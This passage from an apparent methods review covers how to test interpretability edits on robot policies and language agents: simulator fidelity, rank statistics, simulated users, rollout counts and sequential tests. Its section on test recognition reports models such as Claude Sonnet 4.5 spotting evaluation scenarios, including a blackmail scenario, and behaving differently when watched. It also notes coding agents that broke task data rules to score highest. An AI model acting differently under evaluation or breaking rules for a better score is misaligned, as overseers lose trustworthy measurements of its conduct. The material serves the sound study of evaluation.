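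A random vector may be too weak a control for this kind of experiment. According to the news site gentic.news, a team that repeated Anthropic's method on the blackmail scenario found that its control vectors changed behavior as much as the vectors designed to suppress recognition of tests. This account is secondhand and the team used a different model, but it suggests that researchers should build control vectors the same way as the vector under test, but from pairs of sentences that differ in something irrelevant, and run them on the same scenarios at the same strength.

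## How closely the simulator must match the real setting

Most of the rollouts described so far took place in simulated kitchens, shops and offices. Whether that weakens a claim depends on what the claim is about. An Atari agent plays the same program in a test as it does in use, so the emulator, the software that runs the game, is the real setting. Small mismatches can still arise, for example if a reimplementation such as Toybox differs from the original game. But a researcher drawing conclusions about physical robots, or about agents that serve real customers, is using the simulator as a substitute for the real setting.

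### Matching scores and matching effects

For this use, fidelity means that an intervention makes the same difference in the simulator as in the real setting: $\Delta_{\text{sim}}(I)$ should be close to $\Delta_{\text{real}}(I)$. Let $b(I)$ be the simulated success rate minus the real one when the edit $I$ is in place, and $b(0)$ the same gap for the unaltered policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}}(I) - \Delta_{\text{real}}(I) = b(I) - b(0).$$

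If every simulated success rate is 10 points too low, the bias cancels and the estimated effect is correct. If the simulator matches the unaltered policy's real success rate exactly, $b(0)$ is zero, but $b(I)$ could still have any value. Ranking policies correctly is a weaker requirement because it concerns only the order of the scores, and researchers normally check it on unaltered policies.

Suppose three policies put cups on a shelf, and their success rates are 80%, 60% and 40% both on a real robot and in a simulator. By the usual standards the simulator is flawless. A researcher claims that a direction in the best policy's activations controls the strength of its grip. She removes that direction and, as a control, makes an edit of equal size along a random one (all numbers invented):

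| Condition | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 80% | 80% |
| Grip direction removed | 45% | 77% |
| Random direction edited | 72% | 58% |

The simulated fingers have too much friction, so even a loose grip holds the cup. The random edit used as a control makes the hand brush against the shelf, which does little harm in reality but knocks the cup away in the simulator. Removing the grip direction lowers performance by 27 points more than the control does on the robot, but by 19 points less in the simulator, so a researcher relying on the simulator would reject a true claim.

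### Why edits are a hard case

Researchers calibrate simulators on ordinary behavior. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, simulated environments modeled on two common robot setups. They replayed actions from real demonstrations in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the real path. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, fitted 14 friction and inertia parameters to three trajectories. Neither procedure provides much evidence about how accurate the simulator is when an edited policy does something unusual, such as driving the gripper into the table.

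For SIMPLER, Li and colleagues matched the objects' physical properties only roughly. They estimated most densities by asking GPT-4 or searching the web, and used typical friction values for each material. When they varied mass and friction, the ranking of policies held up, though individual success rates moved by up to 15%. That is accurate enough for choosing a policy, but many effects that interpretability researchers report are no larger than that error, and the error cancels only if it affects the edited and unedited policies equally.

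Visual calibration can depend on the unaltered policy's success. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tuned the simulated lighting until the policy succeeded as often as possible. An edit may change which visual details the policy relies on, and the simulator would then need to be calibrated again. Unaltered policies already differ a lot in the visual details they rely on. The policy Octo-Base never succeeded with SIMPLER's original arm colors, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that the policy Open-$\pi_0$ did very badly in SIMPLER at putting an eggplant in a sink, but did well on the real robot.

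Sedlacek and colleagues also replayed one trajectory in both settings and compared the attention maps of $\pi_0$'s action expert on real and simulated images, finding an average cosine similarity of 0.85. This is the right kind of check for interpretability work, but the score would be more informative alongside the similarity between two unrelated real scenes. It also covers only a trajectory that solves the task. The physical-arm replication of activation injection is not a substitute, because the arm replayed recorded commands regardless of the camera input.

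### Correlations and ranking violations

The standard check runs several policies in both settings and computes the Pearson correlation $r$ between their real and simulated success rates. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line. Li and colleagues note that $r$ can swing wildly when the policies perform about equally well, because small random differences then decide it. They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $N$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated ones $S_i$,

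$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

For each policy, MMRV takes the largest real difference in success rate between it and any policy the simulator misranks it against, then averages these values across all policies. If the real success rates are 80%, 60% and 58% and the simulator swaps only the last two, MMRV is $(0 + 0.02 + 0.02)/3 \approx 0.013$. Swapping only the first two gives about 0.133.

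When SIMPLER appeared, its $r$ averaged 0.924 and its MMRV 0.056 for six policies on one of its two robots. The open-loop alternative, measuring errors on recorded demonstrations, did much worse, at 0.308 and 0.375. But SIMPLER pastes its simulated objects onto a photograph of the real background, which works only if the camera stays still. Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, point out that most recent general-purpose policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, and that SIMPLER's scores no longer track their real performance well. PolaRiS builds each scene from a few minutes of video, drawing it with many small colored disks and computing contacts with a physics simulator. Its average correlation with real success was 0.9. SIMPLER is also limited to rigid objects. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) used a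 similar reconstruction method to simulate soft objects as well, and obtained correlations of at least 0.897.

Such figures often rest on a handful of policies. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, has four methods per task, which is too few for stable rank statistics, so its correlations pool 16 pairs of method and task. Pooling produces a correlation even if the simulator ranks the methods at random within each task, because some tasks are easy in both settings and others are hard in both. H2RBench also reports MMRV separately for each task, which avoids this problem.

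### Do simulators get effects right?

None of these checks involves an edit to a network. The nearest evidence comes from changes to the scene, whose effects researchers have measured both in simulators and on real robots. Li and colleagues changed the lighting, background, table texture, camera position and surrounding objects, with two variations of each, and computed

$$\Delta\text{Success}(\text{shift}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2}\big(\text{Success}(\text{shift},k) - \text{Success}(\text{base})\big).$$

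On the real robot, tables in new solid colors lowered performance by 4% on average, and new patterns lowered it by 25%. In SIMPLER the figures were 2% and 24%. Octo-Base had also been more sensitive to the arm's appearance in simulation than another policy, RT-1-X, so the researchers predicted the same for the real robot. When they covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance did drop more. This is some of the strongest evidence for effect fidelity, although it concerns older policies.

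*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five newer VLAs in three simulators and on a real robot, and compared how much different changes hurt them. If $S_d$ is a policy's success rate under change $d$, its relative sensitivity is

$$I_d = \frac{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - S_d}{\max_{d'} S_{d'} - \min_{d'} S_{d'}},$$

which is 0 for the least harmful kind of change and 1 for the most harmful. The table gives the average over policies, followed by how well each simulator predicted the policies' real success rates.

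| Setting | Vision | Layout | Language | Unseen objects | $r$ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.008 | 0.679 | 0.241 | 1.000 | – | – |
| REALM | 0.000 | 0.644 | 0.473 | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.095 | 1.000 | 0.031 | 0.297 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.540 | 0.670 | 0.340 | – | 0.402 | 0.128 |

Someone using VLA-Arena to find a policy's main weakness would have picked the wrong one, even though its results correlate with real-robot results nearly as well as REALM's do, with a correlation of 0.814 for unseen objects alone. Unseen objects hurt performance most on the real robot but relatively little in VLA-Arena, where layout changes hurt it most.

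The evidence is limited because each combination of policy, task and change had only five real rollouts. The sensitivity measure also ignores the absolute size of an effect, so it would look the same if the worst change lowered performance by 5 points in the simulator and 50 on the robot.

Training the policies briefly on data from REALM raised $r$ from 0.785 to 0.878 and brought the sensitivities closer to the real ones. Jain and colleagues likewise recommend a little training on simulated data. This complicates interpretability work because the extra training changes the network. A direction found in the original policy may mean something slightly different in the adapted one, so the researcher would have to test the claim on both.

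### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A biased simulator can still be useful if the researcher measures the bias. Badithela and colleagues ran $n$ trials both on a real robot and in simulation, plus $N$ more in simulation only. With $Y_i$ as the real score and $f_i$ as the simulated score for the same setup, they estimated real performance as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i) + \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i.$$

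The first term corrects the average of the simulated scores. If the researcher picks the paired setups at random, the correction works even with a poor simulator, though it will be noisy. If scores vary equally in both settings and extra simulations are plentiful, the method gives a more precise estimate than real trials alone only when the paired scores have a correlation above 0.5.

The results fit that rule. With 60 paired setups, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25% for a policy whose paired scores had a correlation of 0.72, and by over 20% for $\pi_0$ at 0.59. In another test of $\pi_0$, the correlation was about −0.05 and the method saved no trials. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a related method that gives simulated scores less weight when they predict poorly. For a four-legged robot with a paired correlation of only 0.07, that method used a learned mapping from simulated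 to real scores and reduced the variance of the estimate by about 6%, from $2.048 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.926 \times 10^{-5}$.

These correlations are between single setups and can be far lower than those between policies' average scores, so a simulator may rank policies correctly even if it doesn't accurately predict which attempts will fail.

The same formula works for an edit if $Y_i$ and $f_i$ are differences between edited and unedited outcomes. Suppose the edit lowers success by 30 points across all simulated setups. In the setups tested both ways, it lowers success by 45 points on the robot and 25 in the simulator. The corrected estimate is a loss of 30 + (45 − 25) = 50 points. Simulated differences can contain very little noise. *Do-JEPA* (2026), which trains world models on paired interventions, saves the simulator's complete state, including its contacts and random numbers, and runs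 it twice with the same noise, so repeating a branch reproduces it exactly. A real setup can't be restored this exactly, so each real difference contains the noise of two separate trials. Real and simulated differences will therefore probably correlate less than real and simulated scores do.

### World models as simulators

A world model can also serve as the environment. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the next camera image, and the policy acts on that image. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, using a video generator fine-tuned on robot data, and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials.

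For one policy, the team added distracting toys, changed the background or introduced an unfamiliar object to pick up. The simulated success rates under these changes were consistently too low, but they correlated with the real ones at 0.86. So a simulator can get success rates wrong and still rank changes roughly correctly by how much they hurt performance, as expected if the bias cancels. The comparison covers only four kinds of change, though, and Jain and colleagues found that openly available video models still struggled with physical interaction.

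Realistic images are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate enough to test interpretability claims. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that many world models perform well in open-loop tests, where they predict from real past observations, but degrade sharply once a policy acts on their own output. It also distinguishes predicting what usually follows, $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t)$, from predicting what would follow if someone set the actions, $P(o_{t+1:t+H} \mid h_t, do(a_{t:t+H-1}))$. If the gripper in the training videos closes only around objects, a model may learn that a closed gripper lifts something. An edited policy that closes the gripper on nothing could then appear to succeed.

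Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether actions have the same effects in a world model's imagined trajectories as in actual ones. The actual environment was itself a physics simulator, in which a two-legged figure called Cheetah runs. Vakalis applied matched pulses to Cheetah's joints in the environment and in the world model, from the same starting states, and compared the changes in speed five steps later, using a probe to read the speed from the model's internal state. Before trusting the comparisons, she checked that the probe could read the current speed and could detect the pulses' effects in states computed from the real outcomes.

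Three versions of LeWorldModel, which learns from video without rewards, passed both checks. Their imagined effects were still less accurate than a prediction of no effect, with $R^2$ between −6.33 and −3.36, where 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to predicting no effect. The internal state changed in broadly the right direction (cosines of 0.85 to 0.89), but the part that encodes speed changed in directions nearly unrelated to the correct ones and by 1.7 to 2.6 times the correct amount. A general measure of similarity would not have revealed this. On a coarser test of how well models predict task quantities, LeWorldModel even had less than half the error of a model trained with rewards.

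The severe failure didn't occur in every model or run. Five versions of another model, PreJEPA, had $R^2$ values near zero, and only one of three LeWorldModel runs failed severely on a finger-spinning task. But in every case, the imagined outcomes were less accurate than the probe's readings of the real ones. On Cheetah, the probe itself explained only 13–20% of the variation in real effects for LeWorldModel. Unlike the edits that Yao and colleagues made inside world models, these interventions changed only the actions. They are a fair stand-in for edits to a policy, which also affect the world through its actions.

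### Simulated customers and tools

A language agent's environment often includes a person, and in most tests another language model plays that person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customers in 165 tasks from $\tau$-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than people did. These models gave more information at once and complained less. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49.0% of the time, compared with 15.3% for people, and short 1.0% of the time, compared with 29.0% for people.

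Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also tested 18 tasks with real people. For participants in the United States, the gap between real and simulated success, averaged across levels of difficulty, was 15.1 points. The gap was wider for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), so one simulated user can't represent everyone equally well.

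The agent did better with people than with simulated users on some tasks and worse on others. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. Chance probably explains part of the first gap, because the researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and some tasks with five failures would have had a success in the next five.

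The measure of success can also be wrong. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that $\tau$-bench scored as failures to be successful. (Customers can't see the database, so some of them may have been mistaken.)

Neither study edited an agent's activations, but these gaps could distort an edit's apparent effect. Suppose steering makes an agent ask for missing details. If a simulated customer volunteers every detail, the agent has nothing to ask and the steering looks useless. Real customers often leave details out, so the agent's questions might help a great deal, or annoy them into giving up.

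A simulator must also supply the replies to an agent's tool calls. $\tau$-bench runs its tools on a database, but a script or another language model can generate the replies instead. Fixed replies, like those in Pinto's steering experiments, are enough to measure an agent's choices but not whether it would recover from a failed call. A model playing the tool might accept a misspelled order number that a real database would reject, so the test could miss that an edit has made the agent more prone to such mistakes.

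### Models that recognize a test

A language model may also detect that its surroundings are artificial, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in Anthropic's misconduct scenarios. It can then behave differently than it would in the real setting, even if the simulator reproduces every tool and email exactly.

This can distort the measured effect of an edit. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't. In a simulator, it recognizes 80% of the tests, so it misbehaves in 2% of runs. An edit meant to make it less cautious also lowers recognition to 30%, and misconduct rises to 7%. In real use, the model mistakes only 5% of situations for tests, and the edit lowers this to 2%, so misconduct rises only from 9.5% to 9.8%. The simulator makes the unaltered model look much safer than it is and the edit's effect look much larger than it is, and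 the researcher may conclude that she has found a direction for caution.

A researcher could check whether an edit's effect depends on the model recognizing that it is being tested by running the same edit in scenarios that differ in how realistic they seem. If the effect shrinks as the scenarios become more convincing, recognition is a likely cause. Counting the model's written remarks about tests is not enough, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it, and an edit can stop the remarks without removing the recognition.

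## How many rollouts a claim needs

Even in a perfect simulator, two batches of rollouts from the same unaltered policy rarely succeed equally often. If the policy's true success rate is 90%, a batch of 50 will contain 45 successes on average, but 41 or 49 would not be surprising. So if a policy succeeds in 47 of 50 rollouts before an edit to its activations and 43 of 50 after, chance could easily explain the drop. The number of rollouts needed to rule out chance depends mostly on how small an effect the researcher wants to detect.

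### Comparing two success rates

Suppose a researcher runs $n$ rollouts of the unaltered policy and $n$ with the edit, all independent. Let $p_0$ and $p_I$ be the true success rates and $\delta = p_0 - p_I$ the difference between them. The difference she observes varies around $\delta$ with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_I(1-p_I)}{n}}.$$

She counts a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the edit has no effect, this happens in 5% of experiments, which is what a 5% significance level means. She also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Four times out of five, a normally distributed estimate comes out no more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value, so the true difference has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting $\delta = 2.80\,\text{SE}$ and solving for $n$ gives

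$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_I(1-p_I)\big]}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 200 rollouts per arm. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% requires 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800. An experiment with 50 rollouts per arm has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% only if the rate drops to about 68% or lower.

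Most mechanistic claims require comparing the edit with its matched control, and that gap is usually smaller than the gap between the edit and no edit. If success is 90% without an edit, 80% with a random direction and 70% with the direction under test, telling the two directions apart takes about 290 rollouts per arm. Even if the tested direction lowers success significantly and the random one doesn't, the difference between them may not be significant.

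Real robots rarely get this many trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, say the usual number is 10 to 60 per setting. They tested two policies, Octo and OpenVLA, on putting a carrot on a plate. In 100 trials each, Octo succeeded 68% of the time and OpenVLA 76%. Their tests did not establish which policy was better. They estimate that a confident answer would take about 500 trials per policy if the true rates equaled the observed ones, close to the 490 from the formula above.

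### What a small sample leaves open

The normal approximation breaks down in small samples and near 0% or 100%. The textbook 95% interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, has zero width after 25 failures in 25 tries, as if the researcher had proved success impossible. The Wilson interval instead includes every true rate $p$ that would make the observed rate $\hat p$ unsurprising:

$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

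After zero successes in $n$ rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0 to $3.84/(n + 3.84)$. The intervals that Grant and colleagues give for their physical robot arm match this formula. The table lists how often the arm did the task from the recording instead of the one in its instruction.

| Condition | Stacking recorded, toy instruction | Toy recorded, stacking instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 26/26 (87.1–100%) | 18/26 (50.0–83.5%) |
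| No injection | 0/24 (0–13.8%) | 0/25 (0–13.3%) |
| Random direction | 0/25 (0–13.3%) | 1/23 (0.8–21.0%) |

The injection clearly had an effect in both directions, since even the lowest rate compatible with 18 of 26 is far above any rate compatible with the controls. The size of the effect is much less certain, and a second laboratory could find a rate of 55% without contradicting the first.

Two success rates can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Success in 180 of 200 rollouts gives an interval of 85–93%, and success in 164 of 200 gives 76–87%. These intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, which is the one to report, runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points and excludes zero.

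Small samples are least informative about rare behavior. A robot that never drops a glass in 25 rollouts might still drop more than one in eight. To show with 95% confidence that something happens in fewer than 1% of episodes, a researcher needs about 300 rollouts with no occurrences, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in 100 scenarios that tested for it, which would leave rates up to 3.7% possible even if those scenarios were a random sample of the situations it meets in use.

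Detecting a change in a rare behavior is harder still. In the CoinRun experiment, collisions with right-moving enemies rose from 12 to 97 over 10,000 levels after one edit. Over 100 levels, the researchers would probably have seen none before the edit and about one after it.

### Which observations are independent

Steps within an episode are not independent observations. If an arm heads for the wrong cup and keeps going for 300 steps, that is one wrong choice, and a test that counts 300 can make almost any difference look significant. Whole episodes can also depend on each other, for instance when they share a starting state. If $N$ rollouts come in groups of $m$, they carry about as much information as

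$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group.

In Grant and colleagues' experiments with altered instructions, for example, each success rate for $\pi_{0.5}$ comes from 500 episodes, with 50 episodes for each of ten tasks. All 50 episodes of a task begin from the same starting state. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 500 episodes would be equivalent to about 20 independent ones. If the starting state fully determined the outcome, they would be equivalent to ten. The comparison between instructions is still fair for those ten layouts, because every instruction was tested on the same ones.

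The partial injections have the same problem. At half strength, 34 of 35 episodes followed the recorded task. If the episodes were independent, that would give an interval of 85–99%, but they came from seven pairs of tasks, and all five episodes in a pair shared one recording. Counting a pair only if all its episodes followed the recording gives six of seven, with an interval of 49–97%. At quarter strength, the four episodes that followed the recording came from two pairs. Li and colleagues' continuations with language agents are also grouped, with about 44 branching from each original run.

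A simple remedy is to average within each group first. For their edits to world models, Yao and colleagues had 229 places to intervene, each with three random seeds, but these came from 133 separate episodes or game levels, which they call sources. They averaged the results within each source and then gave every source equal weight:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\Delta_{si}.$$

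They computed confidence intervals with a bootstrap over sources. They repeatedly drew whole sources at random, with replacement, and recomputed the average each time to see how much it varied. Many of the small gains from their learned edits had intervals that included zero. Treating all 687 combinations of place and seed as independent would probably have made some of those gains look real.

### Running both conditions from the same start

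Shared starting states reduce precision when a researcher wants an average over many situations, but they help when she compares two conditions. The variance of the difference between an edited and an unedited outcome is

$$\text{Var}(Y_I - Y_0) = \text{Var}(Y_I) + \text{Var}(Y_0) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_I, Y_0).$$

If hard layouts are hard with and without the edit, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. Suppose a researcher runs both conditions from the same 100 starting states (invented numbers):

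| | Succeeds with the edit | Fails with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without the edit | 81 | 9 |
| Fails without the edit | 1 | 9 |

Success falls from 90% to 82%. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.10, meaning that an edit with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about 10% of experiments. McNemar's test uses only the ten starting states where the outcomes differ. If the edit had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to change from success to failure or from failure to success. The chance of at least nine of the ten changing in the same direction is 2 × 11/1,024, or about 2%.

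Pairing helps most when the edit breaks some episodes and rescues none. Six broken episodes are then enough for significance, because six coin flips all land the same way only 3% of the time. If an edit lowers success from 90% to 80%, about 80 starting states give an 80% chance of at least six broken episodes. Without pairing, the same chance of a significant result requires 200 rollouts per arm. For a fall from 90% to 88%, the requirement is about 400 starting states with pairing and 3,800 rollouts per arm without it.

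To get close to this best case, the two rollouts should also share their random numbers. A policy like $\pi_{0.5}$ should start each action from the same noise in both, and the simulator should draw the same random events. An edit that changes nothing will then leave the rollouts identical. Yao and colleagues also shared the actions, which works for a world model but not for a policy.

The benefit of sharing random numbers shrinks as the two rollouts diverge. Once the arm has knocked over a cup in one rollout but not the other, the same random numbers apply to different situations. With language agents, this happens almost immediately. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) that repeated runs of the same coding agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

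Pairing by task still helps, because some tasks are harder than others, but a lot of noise remains. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of operations research problems, the same agent attempted 107 tasks three times. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. On average, two runs therefore had different outcomes on 22 tasks, about a fifth of the total. An edit with no effect would seem to make the agent fail about 11 tasks it had solved and solve about 11 it had failed.

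### Rerunning the agent and retraining the network

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much overall scores vary between runs. They tested three models, each in two agent programs and at two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the gap. A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points, so two runs of the same agent will differ by more than 4 points about one time in twenty.

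For scores like these, the sample-size formula becomes

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $\sigma = 1.5$, detecting a 2-point change takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark per arm, and a 1-point change about 36. Bjarnason and colleagues' own power analysis gives the same figures. But $\sigma$ differs between tasks and agents, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises measuring it locally before treating a difference of this size as an improvement.

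Variation between identical runs can be much larger relative to the effect with only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was larger than the gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs each favored the weaker combination 28% to 44% of the time, and separating the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs each. Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Someone who looked at three runs would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no violation.

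Another source of variation is training. If a researcher claims something about one particular network, she only needs more rollouts of that network. If she claims that networks trained in a certain way develop a certain mechanism, each trained network is one observation. With $K$ networks and $m$ independent episodes for each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{Km}.$$

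More episodes reduce only the second term.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how large the first term can be. They trained agents 100 times with each of five algorithms on 26 Atari games, and averaged every agent's score over 100 episodes. The median score across games still varied so much between training runs that reliable comparisons needed about 50 to 100 runs, whereas most studies used three to ten. In one case, the algorithm with the lower published score may have been better. They recommend the average of the middle half of the scores, which varies less than the median. Their results concern overall scores. Internal mechanisms may vary more or less between training runs, and an interpretability result from a single trained network can't show how much.

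Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also depend on their random starting weights. Grant and colleagues checked this for one of their comparisons by training SAEs for $\pi_{0.5}$ from three seeds at each of two layers. Copying each position separately beat copying the average with every seed, by 80.0% to 20.0% overall at one layer and 86.7% to 6.7% at the other. Each combination of seed and layer had only ten rollouts, and the intervals overlapped in two of the six combinations, but the consistent direction is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one favorable seed.

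### Testing thousands of features

Suppose a researcher removes each of an SAE's 4,096 features in turn and tests the effect at the 5% level. If none of the features has any effect, about 205 will still look significant. Grant and colleagues examined 15,096 combinations of a concept and a task, where the same procedure would produce up to about 755 false alarms. They counted a feature as critical only if success fell by at least 50 points. That threshold is a sensible protection against small chance differences, provided each combination has enough episodes.

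The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 4,096 tests, each p-value then has to be below 0.000012, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% at that level takes about 680 rollouts per feature instead of 200, or 2.8 million in total. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

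$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and accepts the first $k$ features. If the tests are independent, at most a share $q$ of the accepted features will be false alarms on average. That suits a search for candidates, where a few mistakes do little harm.

The researcher can use fewer rollouts by searching and confirming on separate data. She screens all 4,096 features with a few rollouts or with recorded steps, picks the 20 most promising, and tests those on new starting states. She then corrects for only 20 tests, which takes about 370 rollouts per feature. The new data also gives her an unbiased estimate of each effect. The features that look strongest in a search look that way partly by chance, so their effects tend to shrink when measured again.

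Yao and colleagues chose the strength of each learned edit on validation data and then measured its effect on new episodes and levels. In 68 of 90 combinations of edit, model and task, the sustained gain was lower on the new data, and in 25 an apparent benefit turned into harm. The validation sets held only five to eight sources per task, so the choice of strength must have depended heavily on chance. The new data has to come from new sources, because other moments from the same episodes would share many of the same chance features.

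Whether multiple tests require a correction depends on the claim. Snyder and colleagues compared two robot policies on three simulated tasks, tested each task at the 1% level, and used Bonferroni to bound the overall error rate at 3%. But they wanted to claim that one policy was better on *all* three tasks. They could make that claim falsely only if all three tests were significant, including at least one on a task where the policy was not better. The probability of that was at most 1%. They would have needed the correction if a significant result on any one task had been enough for the claim.

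### Stopping when the answer is clear

If you test repeatedly as rollouts finish and stop once the result is significant, the false alarm rate rises, because each test is another chance for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the overall rate is about 14%.

Sequential tests account for checking the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. In the method Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, the researcher fixes the maximum number of trials and the total false alarm rate in advance. The method spreads that rate over the trials and calculates how large a lead justifies stopping at each point. When they compared two versions of a towel-folding policy on a real robot, the versions succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. The test would have stopped after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum.

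The method proposed a year later by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, also handles partial scores, such as the share of subtasks completed. It works like a series of bets. To test whether an edit does harm, the researcher starts with $X_0 = 1$ and updates it after each pair of rollouts:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi_n\,(r_n^{\text{unedited}} - r_n^{\text{edited}})\big],$$

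where the scores $r$ lie between 0 and 1 and she sets the stake $\xi_n$, also between 0 and 1, before seeing the pair. If the edit does no harm, $X$ doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. So she can stop as soon as it does. With a constant stake of 0.5, eight pairs in which only the unedited policy succeeds are enough if none go the other way, since $1.5^8 \approx 25.6$.

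Partial scores can save many rollouts. On five simulated tasks with a fixed budget of 2,000 rollouts, the sequential test for success and failure needed 1,280, and the new method with partial scores needed 598. But a lower partial score doesn't imply a lower success rate, so the researcher should use partial scores only if her claim is about progress. She should also decide how to award them before seeing any results.

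Both methods assume independent trials, so repeats from a single starting state can make a result seem more certain than it is for other states. Early stopping also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a test is more likely to stop after a lucky streak. A researcher who needs to know the size of an effect should keep running rollouts or measure it again on new starting states.

### Showing that an edit does nothing

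Researchers often want to claim that an edit has no effect, especially when it serves as a control. A test that finds no significant difference can't establish this. Grant and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ an empty instruction on tasks about spatial relations. The model succeeded in 31 of 50 rollouts without injection and in 39 of 50 when the researchers injected activations recorded under the correct instruction, a nonsignificant difference (p = 0.13). The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −2 to 34 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a very large one.

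An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest change that would matter for her claim. She then tests whether she can rule out a fall larger than $\varepsilon$ and also a rise larger than $\varepsilon$, each at the 5% level. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. If the true difference is zero and both success rates are $p$, an 80% chance of passing requires

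$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.28)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

rollouts per arm. At a success rate of 90%, that is about 150 for a margin of 10 points, 620 for 5 points and 3,900 for 2 points. Pairing with shared noise can reduce these numbers a lot, because an edit that really does nothing leaves the paired rollouts nearly identical.

The margin allowed for a control should depend on the size of the claimed effect. A control that changes success by less than 5 points is good enough if removing the feature lowers success by 40 points, but not if removing it lowers success by only 6.

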